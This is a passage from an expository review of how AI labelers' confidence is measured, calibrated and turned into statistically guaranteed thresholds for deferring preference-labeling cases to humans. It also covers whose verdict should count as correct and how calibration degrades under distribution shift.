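The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. E[H(p)] is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if the AI knew p exactly. I(y; p) is the epistemic part, the amount the AI expects to learn about p from one more label.

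On the necklace pair, the AI is sure that p is 0.5, so the total uncertainty of 1 bit is all aleatoric. On the chemistry pair, p is either 0 or 1, and the AI gives each value a probability of 0.5. H(p) is zero for both values, so the whole bit is epistemic. Most real pairs have some of both kinds of uncertainty.

### Estimating the AI's ignorance

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) estimates the two parts without using the AI labeler's internals. The labeler predicts how people's labels will divide. A small statistical model then estimates how many human labels that prediction should count as, using features such as how closely the case resembles cases that people have already labeled. The method adds any actual human labels for the case to this total.

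For example, say the AI predicts an 80/20 split and the prediction is worth five labels, so it counts as four imaginary votes for the first response and one for the second. Ten people then label the pair and split evenly, which brings the count to nine against six and the prediction to 60/40. Total uncertainty rises from 0.72 to 0.97 bits because 60/40 is closer to even, while the epistemic part falls from 0.12 to 0.05 bits. A developer who ranks pairs by total uncertainty would therefore move this pair up the queue just after ten people had labeled it.

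Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds were known exactly. A recent OpenAI model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would come out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions ranged from no information to nearly complete.

With no information about the die, the model's stated confidence averaged 90.9. When the description said only that the die was weighted, confidence averaged 0.4, although the predictions were about equally far off in both cases. With the most informative descriptions, the predictions were almost perfect, but confidence averaged only 14.8. The 90.9 may be reasonable as confidence that equal odds are the best guess for an unknown die, but that kind of confidence is useless for deciding when to ask a person.

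Lail's epistemic estimate did much better. Its rank correlation with the model's actual error was 0.66, and its correlation with the true randomness of the dice was only 0.08. But the test was favorable, because Lail's statistical model was given each die's level of description. Total uncertainty also correlated fairly well with error on the dice, at 0.57.

The harder test used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentence pairs were selected because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. Lail gave the method between zero and ten of the human labels for each of 3,113 pairs, and different rules then chose 10% of the pairs for one more label. The score was how much closer the predictions moved to the full range of human opinion.

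| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking pairs by total uncertainty or by stated confidence was no better than choosing at random. Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, but picking the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. Lail explains that the AI's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every pair, so only the number of existing labels distinguished the pairs. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related score, was inconclusive.

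When a developer has a million new pairs and no human labels yet, label counts can't distinguish between the pairs. If the AI's predictions also deserve equal trust on every pair, ranking by epistemic uncertainty gives nearly the same order as ranking by total uncertainty. The epistemic ranking would help on a first pass only if the predictions deserve much less trust on some pairs than on others, and the statistical model can identify those pairs. That seems likely for a dataset that mixes chemistry and cooking questions, but nobody has yet shown it on real labels.

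### Why a majority vote is a bad target for calibration

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) point out that comparing confidence with accuracy is not a valid test of calibration when people really disagree and a label counts as correct only if it matches the majority.

A forecaster who always knows exactly how people will split can still look miscalibrated if the majority vote sets the correct label. On pairs that divide people 60/40, the forecaster picks the more popular response and reports 60% confidence. That response wins the majority vote every time, so the forecaster is right on 100% of these labels and appears badly underconfident. To look calibrated, the forecaster would have to report 100%, which misstates what people think.

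Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 of the ChaosNLI pairs. The perfect forecaster's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model that matched the majority only 74% of the time, got a better score of 0.14. A standard correction reduced RoBERTa's gap to 0.03 but barely moved its predictions toward the real split of opinion. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the AI's prediction for each case with the share of people who chose each answer. That requires several labels per case, which most data sets don't have.

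Using one number for both the share of people who prefer a response and the AI's confidence that most people prefer it causes problems, because the two can differ. If 60% of people prefer a response, the AI can be certain, and correct, that most people do. Both numbers can be calibrated, the first against the actual share of people who prefer the response and the second against how often the AI is right about what most people prefer.

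The choice of what counts as a correct label also changes whether the AI should defer. Suppose people split 60/40 on a pair of responses, the AI picks the more popular one, and the reviewer is drawn at random.

| What counts as the right answer | AI's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's verdict | 100% | 60% |
| The verdict of another person drawn at random | 60% | 52% |
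| The reviewer's own verdict | 60% | 100% |

Two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). By the rule from the previous section, a free review makes the label worse under the first two definitions and perfect under the third.

The same arithmetic helps explain why AI labelers can seem to understand people better than people do. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the AI agreed with the majority on which argument was more persuasive 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. But a majority's choice varies less than a single person's. The average annotator agreed with the majority 65.2% of the time, which reduces the AI's lead from 16 percentage points to 6.8.

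AI labelers also tend to do worse where people are divided. Five people rated each item in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026). An AI labeler matched the most common rating on 63% of the items where all five people agreed, and on 34% of the items where only two people had chosen that rating. Deferring wherever the AI does badly would therefore send reviewers many cases where one more opinion would settle very little.

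Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that an AI labeler should predict the share of people who prefer each response, so that a developer can tell a 50/50 split from an 80/20 one. They trained two small models to do this, using another AI to simulate the annotators. The share still depends on which people the developer has in mind. All three AI labelers that Jha tested agreed more with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. By contrast, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that on 14 text-labeling tasks, AI labels were generally closer than crowdworkers' labels to those of the original human coders.

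### Three jobs for a human label

A developer can't use statistics to choose a definition, because the choice depends on why they are asking people for labels. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a human label can have, and deferral has a different purpose in each.

In the extension model, annotators try to answer as the system's designers would. OpenAI's researchers described an early version of this in 2022, writing that they were aligning their model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A label that differs from the designers' view counts as wrong, and the designers can overrule it.

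An AI labeler working from a written policy has the same job, so a developer can check both against the designers' own labels on a sample of pairs. When the policy leaves a case open, a paid reviewer can only guess at what the designers want. It makes more sense to ask the designers, who can turn one answer into an instruction covering thousands of similar pairs. Coyne puts matters of style mostly in this category, since the developer is entitled to decide how its own product talks. If that is right, the developer should settle much of the disagreement over length and format that Zhang and colleagues found, and sending those pairs to reviewers one at a time wastes money.

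In the evidence model, human labels are information about something the designers don't know. When this is a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a drug, the deferral rule applies unchanged, and extra labels from competent people make the answer more reliable.

Human labels can also be evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs. The right answer is then the share of people who hold each view, and a single reviewer is a sample of one. If people are evenly split, the estimated share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with a sample of 10 people, and about 5 with a sample of 100. The AI should defer when it doesn't know how opinion divides, but it has no reason to ask if it already knows that opinion divides evenly.

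Polling 100 people about every doubtful pair would be very expensive, but it may not be necessary for training an AI labeler. With the same total number of labels, Li and colleagues got better predictions from 50,000 pairs with one label each than from 5,000 pairs with ten. They used different training methods for the two sets, however, which may explain some of the difference.

In the authority model, people's verdicts count because of who those people are. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but the public arguably deserves a say in whether a chatbot should take a stance. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative group, and the developer has to agree to let their decisions count, including the ones it dislikes.

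The right quality check also depends on the annotators' role. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable test when they are trying to identify the same fact or follow the same policy. If they are supposed to represent a divided public, a good sample may show low agreement, and removing the dissenters would make it less representative.

### Whether a perfect prediction would be enough

If an AI labeler could predict without error how a representative group would vote on the election question, the developer would have no reason to hold the vote under the evidence model. The developer might still have a reason under the authority model, because the group has a standing that the AI and the developer lack, just as an election would still be necessary even if a poll had predicted its result perfectly.

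Someone who thinks prediction is enough could reply that the vote would change neither the label nor the trained chatbot, and that the money could have gone toward questions on which the AI was unsure. On this view, people who care about how chatbots behave get the behavior they would have chosen, with or without the vote.

Predictions of people's preferences are still far from perfect, at least on contested questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked about 1,000 people what a good response to various sensitive prompts should do and avoid. Scores built from their answers correctly predicted an individual's preference between two new responses a little over 60% of the time, and matched the group's overall ordering of two responses about 75% of the time. The 75% is the better guide to how far prediction falls short, because no single score could do very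 well on individuals who disagree with one another.

A model's own answers are an even poorer guide to what the public wants. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The models may still be able to predict other people's views if asked to, and the researchers believe the models have learned about those views. But a developer can check the predictions only by asking people about some of the cases.

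Better models could remove most of these practical objections, but a group can do things by actually voting that it can't do when its vote is only predicted. Its members can reject the options on offer, change their minds after hearing each other out, or hold the developer to the result. A developer could promise to be bound by the prediction instead, which would be fair if the people concerned had been asked and had agreed. Predicting people's labels is therefore enough when the labels serve as evidence, but when they serve as authority, it is enough only with those people's consent.

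This supports ordinary deferral less than it may seem to. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, and a contractor who is sent a pair to label because the AI's confidence was 0.58 is a lone annotator. Inviting the public to take part isn't enough to confer authority either. When OpenAI consulted people on the document that describes how its models should behave, it chose the prompts and candidate responses itself. The CoVal researchers, who built on that work, warn that the public's criteria may conflict with higher principles of model behavior, so a higher score on those criteria isn't always better. That treats the public's answers as evidence, which the company may weigh as it sees fit.

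If a question belongs to the public, whether people vote on it should depend on its subject, however confident the AI is. Asking them about every pair would be impractical, but they can set general rules for an AI to apply. Coyne describes one such method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative body chooses the principles. The AI's confidence could still help find cases that the principles don't settle, which could then go back to the people who chose them.

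## How confidence is measured and turned into a threshold

After deciding whose verdict counts as right, a developer still needs a threshold and a confidence score for every AI label. The methods for producing the score differ a lot in cost and quality. With any of them, a threshold of 0.9 rarely means that 90% of the labels above it are right. To find out how many are right, developers have to compare a sample of AI labels with human ones.

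### Calibration and error ranking

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the labels into bins by confidence, such as ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its labels that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b of the n labels fall into bin b, acc_b is their accuracy and conf_b is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.20 means confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that most benchmarks already contain everything this calculation needs, yet methods built on AI labelers rely on confidence without checking it.

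Error ranking is how well confidence sorts correct labels above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. AUROC is 1 when every correct label ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 when confidence ranks them no better than chance.

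A labeler can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In this invented example, two labelers each judge 100 pairs and get 75 right.

| Labeler | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.5 |

Labeler A is 98% confident on average but only 75% accurate. Even so, deferring to humans on every label below 97% confidence would catch all of its mistakes. Labeler B is perfectly calibrated but gives every label the same confidence, so any threshold accepts all of its labels or none and cannot separate the correct ones from the mistakes.

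Real labelers can come close to B. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. The model's stated confidence had a respectable ECE of 0.096, but its AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance. The probability the model assigned to its chosen label had a worse ECE, 0.185, and a much better AUROC, 0.741. A developer who compared the two signals by ECE alone would choose stated confidence, even though it failed to separate correct labels from mistakes in this test.

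Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard repair, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant T before converting it to a probability. The developer picks the T that best fits a set of human labels. With T = 3, a confidence of 98% becomes 79%. When there are only two options, dividing every raw score by the same constant keeps the labels in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. Li and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, from 0.129 to 0.083, measured against their simulated annotators, without changing the model's verdicts.

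A similar fix works for labelers that score each response. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) averages the gap between two responses' scores over both presentation orders, then rescales it to fit human votes. The resulting probabilities were roughly calibrated for most of the labelers and data sets tested.

### Confidence from the model's own output

The signal that takes the least compute is the label probability, which Lee and colleagues get from the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. It tends to be far too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured it for GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on human-labeled chatbot comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4-turbo matched the human majority 72.4% of the time, and its label probability had an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.642.

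Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so the developer has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. For GPT-4-turbo, this stated confidence was as badly calibrated as the label probability, and its AUROC was only 0.550. Badshah and colleagues tested stated confidence in four open models on three data sets, and AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve combinations. Lail's dice experiment fits this pattern, since stated confidence was highest when the model had no information.

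Agreement over repeated runs worked well in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, but it can't reveal a consistent bias. A model that always favors the longer response will pick it in every run and appear certain. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.45 with label probability and 0.47 with agreement over ten runs.

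Judging each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, exposes position bias, which repetition misses. Suppose a model gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 25% chance when A comes second. Either run alone looks fairly confident, but the average is 60%, which correctly reflects that the model's verdict depends mostly on position. Badshah and colleagues turn this average into an entropy score, which ranks the pairs in the same order as the average probability of the preferred response.

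Averaging the two orders raised AUROC on MT-Bench from 0.704 to 0.777 and accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, AUROC rose only from 0.741 to 0.744. Averaging requires one extra call to the model per pair, and it does not correct a preference for long responses, because swapping the order does not change their length.

### Simulated annotators

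Before *Trust or Escalate* (Jung et al.), developers mostly chose the strongest model they could afford and trusted its verdicts. The paper combined a better confidence signal with a threshold that has a statistical guarantee, and much of the later work extends this combination or competes with it.

The signal, called simulated annotators, imitates a panel of people. The developer collects a few past labels from each of several real annotators, typically five labels from each of five people. The AI labeler then judges the new pair five times, each time after reading one annotator's examples. The confidence is the larger of the two averages

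c = max over y of (1/N) × Σ p(y | pair, examples from annotator j)

where y is one of the two possible labels, j runs over the annotators, and N is the number of annotators. If the examples pull the model toward different verdicts, the average moves toward 0.5.

On AlpacaEval, simulated annotators reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. The method helped weaker models more. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, ECE fell from 0.374 to 0.075 and AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.632. Mistral-7B still made more mistakes than GPT-4-turbo, but its confidence had become a fair indicator of which verdicts were likely to be wrong.

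Imitating real people accounts for only part of this improvement. When Jung and colleagues kept the example pairs but gave them random labels, GPT-4-turbo's ECE on AlpacaEval still fell to 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement came from varying the prompt. On TL;DR, a set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, ECE fell from 0.196 to 0.079 with random labels and to 0.039 with real ones, so the annotators' actual opinions contributed a bit more there. Examples with majority labels did nearly as well as examples from individual annotators, which helps because many data sets don't record who gave each label.

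Badshah and colleagues found that judging each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, separated errors from correct labels much better than polling simulated annotators did. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.777 for the two orders and 0.600 for the simulated panel. But they measured the panel's confidence as the share of five votes that agreed, which can only be 60%, 80% or 100%. Jung and colleagues averaged the underlying probabilities, which distinguishes more levels of confidence. The comparison therefore probably understates what the panel can do, though it does show that two calls to the model can give a useful measure of confidence.

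### Finding wrong labels with a reward model

All of these signals come from asking the labeler about one pair at a time. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead used the whole collection of labels to find the suspicious ones. GPT-4o labeled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. For each training pair, they then took the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose and subtracted its score for the one GPT-4o rejected.

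A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in GPT-4o's labels. A gap near zero or below means the reward model scores the chosen response about the same as the other one, or lower, even after training on this label. Sorted from largest to smallest, the gaps form a curve that drops steeply, flattens out, and drops again. The researchers call the first bend the "elbow" and the second the "knee". Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and wrong labels are concentrated after the knee.

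Humans label examples from the region after the knee, except at the far end of the curve, where the reward model strongly disagrees with the AI label and the method reverses it without human review. The researchers then train the next reward model on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels from the reliable part of the curve. The cycle then starts again.

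After several rounds, with people labeling only 6% of the pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. On TL;DR, with people labeling 7%, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. Repeating the cycle without new human labels left accuracy at about 75%, so the reward model could locate errors, but correcting them required human labels.

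The method can miss consistent biases in GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o favors long responses, for example, the reward model learns that preference, and the affected labels get large gaps and look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check under 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from those that look most reliable. This check would reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a mistake that affects one label in twenty.

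### Learning a confidence score from human labels

A developer can also train a confidence signal instead of choosing one by hand. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) starts from simulated annotators but collects the AI's probabilities under every possible selection of each annotator's examples. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a single confidence score.

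The network learns from pairs of cases, one where the AI agreed with people and one where it didn't. Training penalizes the network unless it scores the agreeing case higher by at least a margin γ. A wider margin separates the two kinds of case more reliably but is hard to achieve when human labels are noisy, so the training procedure adjusts γ as it goes. With the open model Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, this method raised AUROC to 0.705, from 0.616 with simulated annotators.

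Those nine points are expensive because the AI has to answer 155 prompts for every new pair. Each of the five annotators has five examples, which can form 31 different selections, and each selection makes a separate prompt. The network also needs about 3,000 training examples for each data set. A developer with a million pairs might prefer to spend that money on human labels.

Li and colleagues train the labeler itself to state better probabilities. If the model states probability p for an outcome, and y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, the training reward is

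1 − (p − y)²

This is a proper scoring rule, so the model's average score is highest when it states the true probability. If people prefer the second response 70% of the time, stating 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while stating 1.0 scores 0.70. Training reduced ECE from 0.185 to 0.102 on Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-7B. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.153 on that model, but did slightly better than training on Gemma-2-9B.

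### Calibration within groups of cases

A labeler can be well calibrated overall while being overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on a large number of pairs and picks the longer response in half of them. If it is right 70% of the time when it picks the longer response and 90% of the time when it picks the shorter one, its overall accuracy is 80%. A threshold of 0.75 would accept all of these labels, even though 30% of those favoring the longer response are wrong.

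Multicalibration means that confidence matches accuracy within many groups at once, at every level of confidence. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to preference labels with a method called CaLLM. A program takes the AI's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two responses differ. It uses pairs with human labels to find kinds of cases where the confidence is systematically too high or too low, then corrects the confidence in those cases. In the example, it would lower the first group to 70% and raise the second to 90%. The first group would then fall below the 0.75 threshold and be deferred, so this correction improves error ranking, which temperature scaling can't do.

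The experiments covered five data sets and three known biases. CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for those defined by length, and 46% for those defined by whether a response came from the labeler's own model family. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 points on average, because some verdicts flip when the corrected confidence falls below 50%. Giving the program information about which response was longer reduced the calibration error for length groups by about another third.

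These gains depend on plenty of human labels. After correction, the position error was 2.8% on a set of 73,900 comparisons but 13.4% on MT-Bench, which had 709 comparisons. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, and groups missing from the human-labeled data may get no protection.

### How well current models know their limits

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, mostly from 2024 and 2025. When the models stated their own confidence, the ECE was 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.57 for the small GPT-4.1-nano. The more accurate models were generally better calibrated, apparently because they were right more often, not because they were less confident. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, a model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is between 88% and 91% for eight of the 14 models. It is about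 89% for both Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, although Qwen3-235B was right 77% of the time and GPT-4o 50%.

Newer models are more accurate, which by itself narrows the gap, but the latest model isn't necessarily the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models to answer 200 general questions and state their confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped. Two models scored better than the human tester on a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, so models can state their confidence well, at least on multiple-choice questions. Preference labels are a harder test because the model also has to predict how much people disagree.

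### Setting the threshold step by step

A developer who sets the threshold with human labels doesn't need the confidence score to be calibrated. Jung and colleagues use a procedure from clinical trial statistics called fixed-sequence testing. The developer first chooses a target, such as at most 10% disagreement with people among the accepted labels, and a level of certainty, such as 90%. In the notation below, α is the target (0.10) and δ is the chance of missing it (0.10).

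The developer then needs a calibration set, which is a random sample of pairs from the same source as those the AI will label later. Both people and the AI label every pair in the sample. Jung and colleagues used 500 pairs.

For any threshold, let n be the number of AI labels in the sample with at least that much confidence, and k the number of those that disagree with the human label. The observed rate, k/n, may be low by luck. To allow for this, the developer computes an upper bound:

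R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n labels when each has probability R of disagreeing. If the true disagreement rate were above R⁺, a sample would have k or fewer disagreements less than 10% of the time. R⁺ is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, upper bound, and the threshold passes if R⁺ is no higher than α.

Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labels. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6.0% and the bound is about 8.8%, which is under the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. With 15, the observed rate is 7.5% but the bound is about 10.5%, so it fails. The threshold passes with at most 14 disagreements.

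The developer begins with a strict threshold and lowers it one step at a time. With 500 pairs, the results might look like this:

| Threshold | Accepted labels | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 8.2% | pass |
| 0.90 | 140 | 7 | 5.0% | 8.3% | pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | pass |
| 0.80 | 250 | 19 | 7.6% | 10.2% | fail |

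Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed, 0.85. That threshold accepts 200 of the 500 labels, a coverage of 40%. At that rate, people would need to label about 600,000 of a million pairs.

The first threshold has to accept enough labels to have a chance of passing. Even with no disagreements, 21 accepted labels give a bound of 10.4%, so the developer needs at least 22 to meet a 10% target. A 5% target would need at least 45.

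Testing in a fixed order keeps the certainty at 90% no matter how many steps there are. If the developer instead tried 100 thresholds and kept the lowest one that passed, each bad threshold would add another chance of passing by luck. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% risk by the number of tests, so each of 100 thresholds would have to pass at 99.9% certainty. With 200 accepted labels, that would reduce the permitted disagreements from 14 to 7.

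Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The developer can end up with a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above 10% only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Later tests therefore add no risk.

That argument requires an order chosen in advance. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use two thresholds, one for the AI's first verdict on a factual answer and one for a second verdict after a web search. They search all combinations of the two thresholds for the highest coverage. Because the combinations have no single natural order, they also report a cautious version with the Bonferroni correction.

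### Results on human preferences

Jung and colleagues tested fixed-sequence testing on TL;DR with a target of 90% agreement. Mistral-7B judged each pair first, and the system escalated uncertain cases to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4-turbo. Each model had its own threshold. If no model was confident enough, the pair got no AI label. The researchers randomly split the data into calibration and test sets 1,000 times.

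In 90.8% of these runs, the accepted labels met the target of agreeing with people at least 90% of the time, as they should at a certainty of 90%. Coverage averaged 55.7%. Using GPT-4-turbo alone and accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.9 gave 89.6% coverage, but met the target in only 42.0% of runs. Picking the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement rate was under 10%, without the upper bound, met the target in 47.5% of runs at 57.7% coverage. The guarantee therefore reduced coverage very little in this test, although the comparison isn't exact because the last two methods used only one model.

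Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised coverage only slightly, from 60.9% to 63.2%, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Using five also cost more than four times as much.

Badshah and colleagues accept more labels by giving a weaker guarantee. Their method, SCOPE, allows any threshold for which

k ≤ αn − 1

and picks the one with the highest coverage. With 200 accepted labels and a 10% target, it permits 19 disagreements, compared with 14 under the exact bound. In the worked example, it would accept the threshold of 0.80 and keep going.

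SCOPE's guarantee covers the average error rate across all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. A developer has only one calibration set, and the resulting threshold may have a true error rate well above the 10% limit. Over 1,000 random splits, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every model and data set, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A company that sets thresholds for hundreds of projects might accept that, but a developer preparing one important data set would want the stronger guarantee.

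A stricter error target leaves more labels for humans to judge. At a 10% target on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 24.6% of the labels from Qwen2.5-7B and 54.3% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. At a 5% target, it accepted 1.8% and 7.2%. By contrast, a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.9 accepted 90.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's labels, but a quarter of those were wrong.

Jin and colleagues got less reassuring results when they repeated the fixed-sequence procedure with newer open models and an 85% target. When they measured confidence with simulated annotators, 90.8% of runs met the target on AlpacaEval and 90.2% on Chatbot Arena, but only 73.6% did on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF. Their trained confidence score raised these figures to 94.8%, 92.7%, 79.2% and 51.6%. With a different set of models, even the trained score met the target in fewer than 90% of runs on each of the four data sets.

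Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the argument for fixed-sequence testing holds for any confidence score. A badly ordered score should only make the testing stop early and reduce coverage. Small test sets can make some good thresholds look bad, but they don't explain why the plain label probability missed the target in all 1,000 runs on HH-RLHF while accepting 58.6% of the labels. The procedure as they ran it must have broken some condition of the proof. A developer should therefore check the final threshold on human labels that weren't used to choose it.

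A poorly ordered confidence score is a bigger problem when the AI has to pick the best of many responses. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, explain that the AI's probability is spread over all the options, so even an easy choice can get low confidence. They have the AI first make a shortlist that very probably contains the human favorite, then choose from it only if it is confident.

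### What the guarantee covers

With a 10% disagreement target and 90% certainty, fixed-sequence testing guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce a threshold where the accepted labels, taken together, agree with people at least 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, which is often untrue after the prompts or models change.

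The guarantee applies to the accepted labels as a whole, not to any single label or subgroup. A label with a confidence of 0.86 may be much less reliable than the average accepted label, since labels with a confidence of 0.99 pull up the average. Similarly, if 80% of the accepted labels have a 5% error rate and the other 20%, all on medical questions, have a 30% error rate, the overall error rate is 10%.

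A developer can protect medical questions by setting a separate threshold for them with their own calibration set, but doing this for many topics requires many more labels. If 500 calibration pairs are split evenly among ten topics and the AI is confident on 40% of them, each topic has only 20 accepted labels, too few to pass a 10% disagreement target even with no disagreements.

"Agree with people" means agreeing with the human labels in the calibration set. Jung and colleagues used the majority verdict for TL;DR and a single person's verdict for Chatbot Arena. A confidence threshold tends to defer pairs that people disagree on. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five extra human labels for some Chatbot Arena pairs, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs and 81.5% on deferred ones. The 81.5% reflects less agreement than it seems to, because annotators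 choosing at random would side with the majority 75% of the time on average in groups of three and 69% in groups of five.

The guarantee also does not depend on what happens to the deferred cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) treats sending them to people as optional, and the web-search study marked its deferred cases for human review but did not carry out the review. In the worked example, the 50 labels between 0.80 and 0.85 include 7 disagreements, so the AI is right on 86% of them. Under the error target, those pairs go to people even if a reviewer would be right on only 80%.

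## How calibration fails when the data change

A threshold that passes its test on 500 human-labeled pairs has a guarantee only for new pairs from the same source. Distribution shift occurs when a developer applies the threshold to cases that differ from those used to set it. This is hard to avoid in preference labeling, partly because training on the labels causes it.

### What can change

Prompts change when a chatbot attracts new users or its developer adds a new subject. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as an AI labeler does when it picks the better of two responses. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was right 91.1% of the time on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. When it sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, it was right 55.4% of the time,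 and its ECE rose from 0.084 to 0.400. If nearly all of that calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence was still about 95%.

A newer model can write different responses to the same prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when a developer estimates an AI labeler's error rates on one model's responses and reuses them for other models. Even moderate differences in the labeler's error rates between models distorted the results, especially when the developer was comparing two models.

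A new version of the AI labeler can attach different confidence to the same pairs. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Their expected calibration error on the same benchmarks ranged from 0.019 to 0.132, so a threshold that suits one model may be much too low for another. Rewording a question can also change the probabilities. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, put the same questions to Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, both as a choice between labels and in yes-or-no form, and the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average.

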